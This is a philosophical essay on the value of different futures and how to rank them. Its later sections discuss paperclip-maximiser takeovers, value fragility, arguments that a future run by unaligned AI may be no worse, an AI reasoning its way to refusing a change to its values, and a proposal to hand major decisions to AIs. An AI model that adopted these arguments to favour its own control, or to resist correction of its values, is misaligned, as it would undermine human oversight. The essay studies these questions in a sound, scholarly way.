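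In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross asks us to compare three pairs of worlds. In the first pair, both worlds contain the same amount of pleasure, but everyone is virtuous in one and vicious in the other. In the second, the worlds are equal in pleasure and virtue, but people in one understand the laws of nature far better. In the third, the totals of virtue and pleasure are equal, but in one world the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, while in the other it is the reverse. Ross expected us to prefer the first world of each pair, and concluded that four things are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous.

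Welfarists, who think that only welfare is good in itself, reply that nobody can really imagine a world full of vice or ignorance as having just as much pleasure as a better one. Vicious people usually cause misery and ignorant people make harmful mistakes, so we may dislike those worlds out of habit. Hurka's case of a torturer who enjoys the victim's pain is harder to explain this way. Hedonism implies that this is better than if the torturer felt nothing. A hedonist can accept this and add that we are right to find sadism repellent, because sadists do so much harm. That explains why the repulsion is useful, but many people will still think that the pleasure itself makes things worse.

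Philosophers who believe in goods other than pleasure also disagree about which things are good. In *The Ideal*, another chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore considers it almost too obvious to state that affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty are by far the greatest goods. He gives knowledge little or no value on its own, and he gives achievement none. A sceptic could suspect that each philosopher's list reflects how that philosopher lives.

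### Perfectionism and the best things in life

Perfectionism is the theory that certain excellences, such as knowledge, achievement and virtue, are good whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. Hurka's version groups knowledge and achievement together because both involve a match between a mind and the world. In knowledge, the mind comes to fit the world, and in achievement, someone makes the world fit a goal. Both are more valuable when they are wider in scope and better organised. A physical law that explains thousands of facts is more valuable to know than one of those facts, and a long project with many parts is a more valuable achievement than an isolated success. On this account, users of the experience machine miss out on knowledge and achievement, since most of their beliefs are false and they achieve none of their goals.

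Older perfectionists, such as Aristotle, argued that the good life fully develops whatever is essential to being human. This approach becomes much less useful when people can design new natures. If the good of any being is to develop its own nature, a creature built only for bliss fully achieves its good by being blissful. To criticise the uniform bliss future, a perfectionist therefore needs to claim that knowledge and achievement are good for any mind, or that some natures are better than others.

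Welfarists usually object to perfectionism on the grounds that excellence without enjoyment seems pointless. A galaxy of scholars who understood everything but felt nothing would seem to many people like a poor outcome. Perfectionists can avoid this objection by also valuing pleasure, as most do, but they then have to weigh pleasure against excellence.

Perfectionists also disagree about whether to add up excellence across people. Hurka notes that for Nietzsche the value of a society depended mainly or wholly on its few best members. On that view, common-sense utopia could be as good as the varied future with far fewer people, if its greatest artists and scientists were equally good. The objection is that it would then hardly matter how everyone else's life went.

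In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit considered a less extreme view as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He suggested that losing one of the best things in life makes an outcome worse, even if it brings a great net benefit to the people affected. In his example, as a population grows and its quality of life falls, it first loses Mozart's music, then lesser music, until only Muzak and potatoes are left. On this view, the barely-good future could be worse than common-sense utopia despite having far more total welfare.

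A welfarist can reply that Mozart matters because hearing Mozart is a better experience than hearing Muzak, so welfare already includes the difference. Parfit's view also faces the earlier problem of tiny steps, since at some point a barely noticeable decline in the music would have to outweigh any number of extra happy lives. And a population of barely happy people could presumably keep a few masterpieces, which would avoid the loss Parfit describes without making most of their lives any better.

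### Wild nature

Hurka gives two thought experiments about nature. In the first, which originated with the philosopher Richard Routley, the last human alive can either set off a bomb that destroys all remaining life or let the plants and animals live on. Many people think using the bomb would be seriously wrong. In the second, humans can plant life on a barren Mars, without any loss to themselves, and let it evolve. If only human minds had value, there would be no reason to do this.

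Animals can feel, so a welfarist can oppose the bomb for their sake, provided their lives are worth living. To test whether nature has value beyond welfare, we should suppose that only plants are left. Setting off the bomb may still seem wrong, but perhaps because destroying a forest for no reason shows contempt, which is a judgement about the person. If an asteroid is going to hit the planet instead, there is no person to judge, and we can ask whether an unvisited forest is better than bare rock. This is very similar to Moore's question about the two worlds, so people who rejected his answer will probably also deny that the forest is better.

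Some environmentalists value whole ecosystems in themselves, and others value the variety of species. Either way, it is unclear whether we should preserve nature as it is or create more of it. Forethought mentions environmentalist views on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as an eternal nature preserve. On such a view, common-sense utopia is better than any future that uses every star. But if life makes Mars better, it should make other barren planets better too, which is a reason to spread it as widely as possible. Welfarists have a serious worry about spreading life, because animals' lives on Earth may have been bad on average, and if so, evolution on a billion new planets could repeat that suffering a billion times.

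### Progress and the survival of humanity

The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano held that a process that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to bad, even if both contain the same amount of good. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm later took up the idea. Suppose history has ten ages of equal length, and their values either rise from 10 to 100 in steps of 10 or fall from 100 to 10 in the same steps. Both histories total 550, so the area under Ord's curve is the same, but many people would prefer the one that rises.

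One reply to the view that progress has value of its own is that rising histories contain more hope and declining ones more regret, and that these feelings are already part of welfare. Another is that the order of events matters in a single life because one person lives through it, while people in different ages never meet. Valuing progress also violates separability, so it faces Parfit's objection about ancient Egypt. It can even imply that making an early age worse improves the whole history. If the bonus for progress were twice the rise in welfare from the first age to the last, making the first age worse by 10 would lower total welfare by 10 but raise the bonus by 20. Defenders can avoid this by keeping the bonus small, but then it will rarely change a ranking.

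The survival of humanity might also be good in itself. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. Scheffler thinks that many of our activities, such as seeking a cure for cancer, would then seem much less worthwhile. We apparently depend more than we realise on other people living after us. Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), argues that humanity is valuable in itself, and that valuing it properly includes wanting it to last. Frick's view can explain why extinction would be bad without assuming that extra happy lives make a future better.

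A welfarist can say that Scheffler's case is about the effects of bad news. Someone who never heard about the coming disaster would go on working contentedly, so the case may show that people need to *believe* in a future. A welfarist can answer Frick by imagining that humans die out painlessly and leave the world to happier, kinder and wiser beings. If humanity has value in itself, something has been lost. But the sense of loss may be only attachment to our own kind, which an impartial ranking should leave out.

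Frick's view also gives size much less importance. The varied future has 10^21 times as many lives as common-sense utopia, but humanity doesn't last any longer in it, and some of its strangest minds may not count as human.

### Ways of combining goods

The simplest way to combine several goods is to give each a weight and add them up. Hurka points out that a claim such as "knowledge counts twice as much as pleasure" means little by itself, because we could reverse the ratio by measuring one of the goods in a different unit. We need to know how much of one good a person would give up for a given amount of another.

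When futures are this large, it also matters whether a good's total value grows with the number of lives. If the survival of humanity is worth 10^20, it is worth more than all the welfare in common-sense utopia, but only 10^−21 as much as the welfare in the uniform bliss future. Goods that exist once, such as Earth's wilderness or the survival of our species, therefore make almost no difference to an additive ranking of the largest futures unless their weights are enormous. Goods within each life, such as knowledge and friendship, can change that ranking. If together they add more than 20 points to the average life in the varied future, that future ranks above uniform bliss.

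One way to keep welfare from outweighing every other good is to give one of those goods absolute priority, so that even the smallest amount of it is better than any amount of welfare. Ross did this for virtue, writing that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that, on this view, a world full of pain would be better than a world full of pleasure if the happy world contained one more minor sin. This is very hard to believe when 10^39 lives are at stake. Hurka argues that virtue is in one respect a lesser good than its object. On his view, compassion for someone's pain can't be as good as the pain is bad, or we would have a reason to welcome suffering for the sympathy it causes.

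Moore's *principle of organic unities* is the claim that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. If two things are worth *a* and *b* on their own, and combining them in a certain way adds a value *c*, which may be negative, the whole is worth *a* + *b* + *c*.

Two invented futures with equal populations show how the value of enjoying one's knowledge can change a ranking. In Divided, half the people are in bliss and know nothing, and the other half understand a great deal and feel nothing. In Joined, everyone has fairly good experiences and fairly wide knowledge, and enjoys understanding things. Suppose enjoying one's own knowledge adds 20 units of value to a life.

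| | Pleasure | Knowledge | Value per life by adding | Value per life with organic unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 100 for half, 0 for the rest | 0 for half, 100 for the rest | 100 | 100 |
| Joined | 45 for everyone | 45 for everyone | 90 | 110 |

If we add the two goods, Divided ranks first because it has more of each on average (50 against 45). This holds for any positive weights. If organic unity adds a bonus of more than 10, Joined ranks first, because only its people have both goods together.

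John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures, as Hurka interprets it, takes this much further. Pleasure alone and reading poetry without enjoying it are each worth little, but enjoying the poetry is worth a lot. On a theory like this, the uniform bliss future loses almost all the value it could have had. Other theorists get a similar effect by treating the value of a future as the product of several factors.

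Moore also used the principle against one of Sidgwick's arguments for hedonism. Sidgwick had argued that pleasure must be the only good because a world without it would have no value. Moore replied that pleasure could be necessary for value without being the only good, since adding knowledge or love to pleasure might improve the whole even if neither had any value alone. But if goods interact in this way, comparisons like Ross's are less informative, because knowledge might improve one world without improving a very different one by the same amount, or at all.

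All these methods assume that we can place the results on one scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang disputes this in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Suppose we compare the uniform bliss future with the varied future and can't call either one better. If they were equally good, making the copies' bliss slightly more intense would make the uniform future better, but to many people it wouldn't seem better. Chang concludes that in such cases the two things are *on a par*, a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good.

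Futures that are on a par can still be compared. A version of the varied future with shallow knowledge and dull art would be clearly worse than uniform bliss. Small improvements could turn it into the varied future, and Chang argues that no such improvement could make two comparable things incomparable. Critics reply that arguments from small steps are unreliable, since similar reasoning would prove that removing grains one at a time never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. John Broome suggests that "better" is vague, so in hard cases it is indeterminate which future is better, and no fourth relation is needed.

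On either account, the gamble method from the first section no longer gives the varied future an exact value, because a range of probabilities would balance equally well. Futures that differ greatly could still have a clear order. For example, both the varied future and uniform bliss could be plainly better than the empty one. It is harder to say what happens as the number of blissful copies grows. If adding enough copies would make uniform bliss better, parity only makes the ranking less precise. Otherwise, no amount of bliss can outweigh the varied future's other goods, and defenders of parity face much the same objection as Ross did about virtue.

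## Would an expansion driven by a trivial objective be worth little?

People usually get knowledge, friendship and beauty by wanting them and working for them. In the two paperclip futures, whatever controls the reachable universe has making paperclips as its only goal, so any other good has to come about as a side effect. The example goes back at least to 2003, when Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with the top goal of making paperclips, which turned first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Other writers use titanium cubes, cheesecake or corporate profit as the trivial objective.

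### Yudkowsky's argument

Many people feel that a galactic civilisation could be worth having even if its members were nothing like us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, partly agrees. In *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay that the website Read the Sequences hosts, Yudkowsky welcomes the thought of strange beings with pleasures we couldn't understand, but thinks that such a future would come about only if its makers had inherited human values in some detail. Without that inheritance, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". The argument has roughly four steps:

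1. Valuable things exist because some agent that values them acts to create them.
2. The values that favour them came from one species' evolutionary history, and most possible minds would lack them. This includes broad-minded values, such as delight in unfamiliar kinds of mind.
3. If minds without these values control everything, nothing is left that works to make the universe valuable.
4. The universe's resources then go into whatever those minds do want, which will probably seem pointless to us.

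Natural selection is an obvious counterexample to step 1. It has no aims, yet it produced affection, curiosity and joy. Yudkowsky responds that we judge evolution's results by values that evolution gave us, so it is no surprise that we approve of some of them. This explains why the outcome looks so lucky, but in making the argument he also concedes that things we value can arise without anyone aiming at them.

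A later, more careful version of the argument is easier to defend. *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claims only that the main reason to expect some feature of minds in the distant future is that something wants it there. Evolution modifies what already exists and leaves many side effects in place. A superintelligence could redesign itself and remove any part that didn't help it reach its goals.

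Yudkowsky also describes three minds, each of which has almost all human values but lacks one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values certain feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, without doing either.
- A mind that values everything except subjective experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible, because consciousness is so poorly understood.

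Yudkowsky thinks each of these losses would ruin the future. But the first mind produces something very like the uniform bliss future, and the second lives in an experience machine of its own making. A hedonist would think both futures excellent. As the last section showed, an objective-list theory makes them nearly worthless only if pleasure has very little weight or is worth little without the other goods.

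The case of the mind without experience should persuade more people, because a future without consciousness has no value under hedonism or any other theory on which value requires someone to be conscious. Such a future would plausibly contain almost nothing of value, while many people would regard a future without boredom as impoverished and some would regard it as ideal.

### Does every capable mind need novelty?

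Critics of the boredom case argue that any capable agent will explore, whatever it wants, because new information is often useful. They also argue that the mind that doesn't care whether its feelings match reality would still need accurate beliefs, because an agent with false beliefs is bad at getting what it wants. One critic predicted that a paperclip maximiser's career would make more interesting reading than all the books written on Earth so far, because the maximiser would have to solve hard mathematical problems, develop new technology, study its own history and prepare for meetings with aliens.

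Yudkowsky answers that useful exploration comes to an end. In the textbook example, an agent faces a row of levers with unknown rewards and doesn't have time to try them all. Its best strategy is to try enough levers to learn how the rewards vary, then pull the best one until time runs out. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the same supplement as *Losing the Future*, applies this to a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe, never repeating itself. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. It would understand that humans find this boring but would have no reason to care.

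The AI would also have no reason to acquire human curiosity, because it could estimate how useful a piece of information might be and look for it without enjoying the search. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider whether we could persuade an AI that wants titanium cubes to value happiness. The AI might correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it would also predict that its future self would make fewer cubes because it would spend resources on being happy. By the AI's present standards, that is a reason to refuse.

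The lever example assumes that the agent faces one stable problem. A paperclip maker might know the best way to make paperclips and still need to think about rivals, aliens or faults in its own machinery. It would have reason to keep exploring for as long as those dangers lasted. Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds if dealing with them takes only a small part of the available resources, but not if competition forces the paperclip maker to keep innovating on a large scale.

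If the explorers in the cheesecake future were conscious and enjoyed exploring, that future could contain more welfare in its first million years than common-sense utopia does in a billion. On the figures used for the example futures, an average reachable galaxy has about 5 × 10^11 stars and could support about 5 × 10^25 century-long lives in a million years, which is fifty million times as many lives as common-sense utopia contains.

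So exploration can produce a negligible fraction of the value the future might have held and still be very valuable in absolute terms. The critic who imagined the books claimed only that a paperclip maximiser would probably produce more value than human history has so far, but much less than an AI that shared human values. Yudkowsky replied that there might be nobody there to see the result, and that there would certainly be nobody to be happy about it. Their dispute is therefore largely about consciousness, though it appears to be about boredom.

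### Paperclips with nobody there

Under hedonism, a future full of paperclips but without any minds has no value, the same as an empty future. It can be better than the empty future only if some value exists that nobody perceives.

Moore's two worlds give little reason to value a future full of paperclips. Someone who thinks unseen beauty is valuable will probably prefer galaxies of stars and varied landscapes to galaxies of identical bent wires. On that view, the mindless paperclip future is worse than the empty one, because the expansion destroys the beauty that was already there. Some people take comfort in the idea that the paperclips would at least be a permanent mark left by humanity, but it is hard to see why this would matter impartially when nobody will ever know the mark is there.

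A more serious possibility is that preferences count even without consciousness. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, whose views are closer to preference utilitarianism than to hedonism, suggests that an AI could show strong preferences in its behaviour without having any experiences. If satisfying such preferences is good in itself, the industry that makes the paperclips might get much of what is good for it. Many philosophers disagree. Peter Singer, for example, argues that only beings that can feel have morally relevant interests. If goal-directed behaviour were enough, a thermostat would have an interest in keeping the room at 20 degrees. Barnett would exclude the thermostat by asking whether the preference comes from a complex mind.

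A preference theory that includes unconscious machines would still need a way to decide how many subjects there are. An automated industry that covers 10^22 stars could be one agent with one satisfied preference, or a separate agent in every factory. Its satisfaction might add no more value than one person's on the first description, and an astronomical amount on the second. Hedonism at least has a natural unit, since experiences belong to particular minds at particular times, but unconscious machines have no experiences to count.

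Other civilisations could also make the mindless expansion worse than extinction. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, participants consider whether the value of a future controlled by a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) "rounds to zero". One participant thinks this future would probably be somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, because aliens might otherwise have used the same resources, but considerably better than a universe whose resources nobody ever used on a large scale. The participant attributes about half of this future's value to the AI itself being valuable, which is impossible in the mindless paperclip future.

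### Paperclip makers who enjoy their work

On some theories, the ranking changes if the workers are conscious. In April 2024 Barnett argued that total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible regardless of whose it is, have no clear reason to think that a future run by unaligned AIs would be worse than one run by humans. On their view, if the AIs are conscious and get satisfaction from achieving their goals, that satisfaction counts, even if the goals seem arbitrary to us.

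Barnett compares an AI's wish for a paperclip with a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch. Neither object seems to matter much in itself. We don't usually dismiss the watch owner's pleasure for that reason, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the AI's.

The comparison refutes the direct inference from "the goal is worthless" to "the future is worthless", but it doesn't show that the two lives are equally good. The watch owner presumably also has friends, projects and things to learn, while the paperclip workers want only to make paperclips. On an objective-list theory, their lives would lack most of what makes a life good, although they might contain a surprising amount of achievement. On Hurka's account, carrying out a vast and complex project is valuable as an achievement, and few projects could be larger than converting 10^22 stars. A critic could reply that an achievement has value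 only if its goal was worth pursuing.

On the total view, the conscious paperclip future is a tenth as good as uniform bliss, but about 10^20 times as good as common-sense utopia. Anyone who holds this view and calls that future nearly worthless must be comparing it with what the same resources could have achieved. The conscious paperclip future is also far better than common-sense utopia on the critical-level view with c = 5, because each worker is 5 points above the critical level. If c were more than 10, every worker would make the future worse. On the average view and the variable-value view with K at a trillion, it is only an eighth as good as common-sense utopia.

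However, real paperclip makers might not be conscious. Barnett thinks advanced AIs probably would be. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a very simple worm more than 530 million years ago. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a system processes information, and an AI could process information in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess, without much confidence, that a superintelligence could transform the universe without being conscious, just as the chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling pleasure or pain. They think a superintelligence is well under 50% likely to end up caring about consciousness, and even less likely to care about happy experiences.

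The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a more specific reason for doubt in reply to Barnett. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to make that possible. In current AI training, a separate procedure adjusts the system according to its score, and the system doesn't receive that score as an input. AIs might therefore never need anything like pleasure or pain. Shah thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that something like this was true, but said the number was made up.

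### Value as a by-product

Even if the workers are conscious, there may be too few of them, or their lives may fall too far short of the best possible ones, to produce much value. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett mainly with this argument. Greenblatt expects nearly all future value to come from people deliberately trying to create it. In Greenblatt's view, only a tiny fraction of the available computing power would go towards economic production, and only part of that would involve experiences that matter morally. Someone who wanted to create good lives could get far more value out of the same computer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in 2018. If an AI wants certain objects to exist, and those objects happen to be conscious, the amount of valuable experience will probably still be insignificant because nobody is optimising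 for it.

A simple model makes the reasoning easier to check. Let R be the fraction of reachable resources that a future uses, *s* the share of those resources that goes into conscious minds, and *v* the value that those minds produce per unit of resources, where the best possible minds score 1. Then:

V = R × *s* × *v*

The table applies the model to four cases. The figures in the first and third rows are invented for illustration. The others follow from the example futures, with the welfare of the uniform bliss future as the maximum.

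| Future | R | *s* | *v* | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips with few conscious workers | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Conscious paperclip future | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Civilisation that spends a tenth of its resources on creating excellent lives | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 10^−21 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 × 10^−22 |

The paperclip future with few conscious workers is worth a thousandth as much as the civilisation that makes a modest deliberate effort, which supports Greenblatt and Christiano. The conscious paperclip future is worth as much as that civilisation only because it has as many lives as the uniform bliss future. A real paperclip maker would have little reason to keep so many workers. Its goal is to turn matter into paperclips, and once it has converted a region, any remaining workers are raw material. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI making titanium cubes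 would need sophisticated, possibly conscious thought in more than a small part of its machinery.

The value per unit could be low as well. Greenblatt guesses that even agents who want to create good experiences might disagree so much about which are best that one agent's efforts would be worth a hundredth as much by another's standards. If nobody had tried to improve workers' experiences, those experiences could be worth much less than that, and the workers might even suffer.

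The conclusion can flip in two ways. First, a human civilisation might put very little deliberate effort into creating value. Suppose it spends a share *d* of its resources on creating the best possible lives, and the rest produces value as a by-product at a rate *b*. Its total value is *d* + (1 − *d*)*b*, while a paperclip future with the same by-product rate is worth *b*. The human future is therefore better by *d*(1 − *b*), which is positive whenever *d* is above 0 and *b* is below 1. But if *d* is only one in a million, the advantage is at most one in a million, and a small difference between the two futures' by-product rates can outweigh it.

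Second, the paperclip makers' by-product rate might be higher than a human civilisation's. Suppose the humans spend nothing on creating good lives and their by-product rate is 0.0001. Paperclip makers with a rate of 0.001 would then produce ten times as much value. If the humans spent a tenth of their resources on creating good lives, the paperclip makers would need a rate of just over 0.1 to do better.

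Barnett argues that a human-run future might consist of a fairly small population with very high incomes, while AIs might be more inclined to multiply. Few people are total utilitarians, most want wealth and comfort for themselves and their families, and many would leave large areas of nature untouched. Barnett adds that an AI that enjoys itself for selfish reasons produces as much welfare as one that somebody else created to be happy.

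Greenblatt replies that purely selfish agents wouldn't create many others. Ten billion rich humans, however happy, would use a tiny fraction of what space could support. Trade could also give altruists influence out of proportion to their numbers. Suppose people with 10% of the wealth want to create good lives, while those with the other 90% compete for status by buying land on Earth or the prettiest stars. The altruists could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. If that is right, the deliberate share could be well above 10%.

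In Shah's toy model, the share of resources that goes to utilitarianism depends on which values survive. There are a million possible sets of values, and utilitarianism is one of them. If human values include a thousand of these sets, including utilitarianism, and each gets an equal share of the resources, utilitarianism gets a thousandth. If the surviving values were drawn at random, it would get only a millionth on average. Barnett objected that future generations of humans might also have different values, and that an AI trained on human writing won't have random ones. Shah agreed that values can drift between generations but expected future humans to have much more in common with us than unaligned AIs would.

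The choice of comparison matters even more than these estimates. The paperclip future with few conscious workers scores 0.0001, which is still about 10^17 times the score of common-sense utopia. So if value grows in proportion to resources, the by-product argument shows that the conscious paperclip makers achieve almost none of the value they could have, but not that their future is worse than a small and excellent one.

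### Which AIs would be good successors?

The paperclip example may be unrealistic. Many people accept that such an outcome would be a disaster but expect real AIs to want something more interesting. Christiano thinks this optimism comes from treating AIs like our children, who might spread through the universe and create strange new forms of art. We could just as well compare them to corporations. An automated PepsiCo might expand across galaxies in pursuit of some equivalent of profit, and few people would be happy to leave the universe to it.

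The corporate comparison is useful because a company can be highly capable and inventive even if its central aim isn't good in itself. But the value of today's companies belongs mostly to their workers and customers. The dispute in the by-product argument is over whether the automated version would have anyone in those roles, and how well their lives would go.

Christiano asked more generally which AIs would be good successors. An AI counts as one if giving it control of the world would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI (one that tries to do what its makers want). If extinction has zero value, a good successor must produce a future at least 90% as good as the aligned AI's. Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but thought that further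 reflection could reduce this to zero or raise it above 90%.

One possible successor is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation. Humans could study it and hand over control only if its members seemed kind, for example if they would do the same for another civilisation. A reader objected that this test selects beings whose values already resemble ours, so it doesn't show that an AI with alien values would be a good successor. Even if we knew how to build a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned AI, because it would leave more time to decide before doing anything irreversible.

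More recent writers still disagree about how likely a good successor is. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they would like humanity to one day build minds greater than its own. But they think a superintelligence that developers rushed to build would be unlikely to want a universe of flourishing minds, even if it were conscious.

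The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which recommends eventually giving AIs most of the important decisions, provided they have shown good motives, coherent preferences and a willingness to revise their moral views. They should also have proved themselves on less important tasks, such as running a company.

This proposal relies on a version of the by-product argument that applies to humans too. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world optimised for a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of one optimised for the correct theory, and that a world nobody optimised for any moral theory would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value, and so less than 1% of the best. Bentham's Bulldog expects human control to produce this unguided world by default, because people seldom try to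 work out what would be best and often fail to act on their answers. These estimates depend on extra resources continuing to add value in proportion. But if they are roughly right, a future full of human consumers could waste most of its potential for the same reason as a future full of contented paperclip makers.

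## By whose standard is an objective trivial?

Nearly everyone in the debates of the last section agreed that making paperclips is a trivial objective. A paperclip maximiser might find it just as obvious that pursuing happiness is trivial. If one side is correct, "trivial" describes the goal itself. If neither is, the word may describe only how far the goal is from our own, much as "foreign" describes a place relative to the speaker's home.

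### Realists, subjectivists and relativists

Realists about value hold that at least some truths about what is good don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, adds that these truths must be independent even of the attitudes we would have after reflection. If one of these truths is that only conscious experience has value, the mindless paperclip future would be worthless even if every human came to love paperclips. A maximiser that disagreed would be mistaken, however carefully it had thought.

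But realism alone doesn't show which goals are trivial. Its definition allows for an independent truth that paperclips are wonderful and joy is pointless. Realists need further reasons to think the truth favours joy, and Street's paper argues that they can't have any.

Idealised subjectivists instead tie value to what we would endorse after reflection. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009, first published 1989) proposes that something is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it in ideal conditions. These conditions might include knowing all the facts and having consistent judgements. On this view, we can be wrong about whether a goal is trivial, because we might value it now but not after reflection. But Lewis also asks who "we" are, a question that is hard to avoid when considering a paperclip maximiser.

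The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Subjectivism and moral authority*, imagines a maximiser that understands every non-evaluative fact, has reflected exhaustively and still wants only paperclips. A human subjectivist can call its future worthless without adding "to me". The word "good" might refer to things like joy, love and beauty, even when we discuss situations where we would want something else. Joy would then still be good if we all came to love paperclips. But the maximiser can use its own word for "good" in the same way and call joy worthless. If the two meet on an empty planet and refuse to share it, nothing outside them favours either side, just as nothing would in a fight between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser.

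The same problem arises for goals that are much worse than trivial. Carlsmith mentions a standard example, an ideally coherent Caligula who wants only to maximise suffering and would still want this after perfect reflection. A subjectivist can oppose this Caligula but can't show that Caligula is mistaken by his own standards.

There may not be a single answer even for one person. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists indeterminacy among the problems with idealised subjectivism. If one way of idealising somebody produced a lover of novelty and another produced a hedonist, the theory wouldn't settle whether the uniform bliss future is trivial by that person's standards.

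Relativists try to make sense of disagreement between beings who would never converge. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, takes up the worry that the same things might not appeal to all of us. If nothing had value unless it appealed to everyone, a single dissenter could leave the world without any value. If "valuable" meant "valuable by my standard", a human and a paperclip maximiser wouldn't contradict each other, since each would be describing its own standard. On a relativist theory, they disagree about one claim, but its truth depends on who assesses it. "The paperclip future is worthless" is true from our standpoint and false from the maximiser's. A relativist can assert it sincerely, but can't add that it is true independently of any standpoint.

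So only a realist can call the paperclip future worthless in the strongest sense. A realist, a subjectivist and a relativist who care about the same things could still rank the seven example futures identically, but they would disagree about what makes the ranking correct and whether a maximiser that reversed it would be mistaken.

### Trivial work and worthwhile lives

Even if a goal is worthless, the lives spent on it could still be good. Philosophers disagreed about this long before the paperclip maximiser thought experiment. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a rock up a hill for ever. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 47 Chapter Summary*, the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that if Sisyphus had an irrational but deep desire to push rocks, we would have to think of him as happy. The workers in the conscious paperclip future are in much the same position, because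 they want only more paperclips and keep getting them.

Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that people have meaningful lives when they engage lovingly and productively with objectively worthwhile projects. By this standard, the paperclip workers' contentment wouldn't make their lives meaningful. The view is open to the charge of elitism, since somebody has to decide which projects are worthwhile. Taylor later moved closer to Wolf's position and made creativity the test of a meaningful life. Inventing a new kind of factory might meet that test, but running the same machine for a century wouldn't.

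Taylor also considered a Sisyphus whose stones end up in a beautiful, lasting temple, and thought the work would then have a point. Paperclips last too, so a galaxy full of them must lack something other than permanence. A hedonist would rank these futures only by the pleasure and pain in them, whether or not the work had a point or its products lasted.

### Value fragility

If "trivial" means "far from our values", it matters how far a goal has to be from them to count as trivial. *Value fragility* is the claim that even a small distance is enough, because a future intensely optimised for slightly different values will be worth little by ours. Carlsmith examines the idea in *An even deeper atheism*, an essay that starts from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*.

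Fragility and the claim that reflection leads people apart are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose two friends have slightly different temperaments. Reflection might leave them with somewhat different values, yet each might think the other's ideal future nearly as good as their own. Or reflection might lead almost everyone to the same values, and they might see the ideal future of anyone with even slightly different values as worthless. The friends should expect to find each other's ideal futures almost worthless only if both claims are true.

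The main argument for fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. Carlsmith gives a rough outline of this version, known as extremal Goodhart:

1. Two slightly different sets of values mostly agree about a limited range of familiar options.
2. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, including arrangements of matter that nobody has ever considered.
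3. Across that larger range, the agreement breaks down, so the fact that a future is the best possible by one set of values tells us nothing about how it scores by the other.
4. We should therefore expect it to be about as good, by our values, as a random arrangement of matter. Most people would give that a value near zero.

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share the same track through the city, so it doesn't matter which train you take there. Further out, one line goes to Richmond and another goes in the opposite direction, to Warm Springs. In the same way, utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if they took their theories to extremes, Alexander suggests, utilitarians would want to fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious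 believers would want to sing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Step 3 is the weakest. Suppose we score futures in standard deviations above the average arrangement of matter, and the scores on the two sets of values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. If an optimiser finds a future that scores *s* by its own values, the score we should expect by ours is

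E = *r* × *s*

With *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, we should expect a score of 9, which is most of what an equally powerful search guided by our own values would have found. In this model, a strong correlation that holds at every level protects us even against extreme optimisation. Fragility requires the correlation to collapse at the extremes, and Carlsmith says a full argument would need to explain when and why it does.

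The loss also depends on how goods combine. Suppose we value ten goods, an optimiser values only nine of them, and there are 100 units of resources. Let the value of each good be the square root of the resources it receives. If we add up the ten values, our best division scores 31.6 and the optimiser's scores 30, so leaving out one good loses only about 5% of the value. If we multiply the ten values, the optimiser's division scores zero, because the omitted good has a value of zero.

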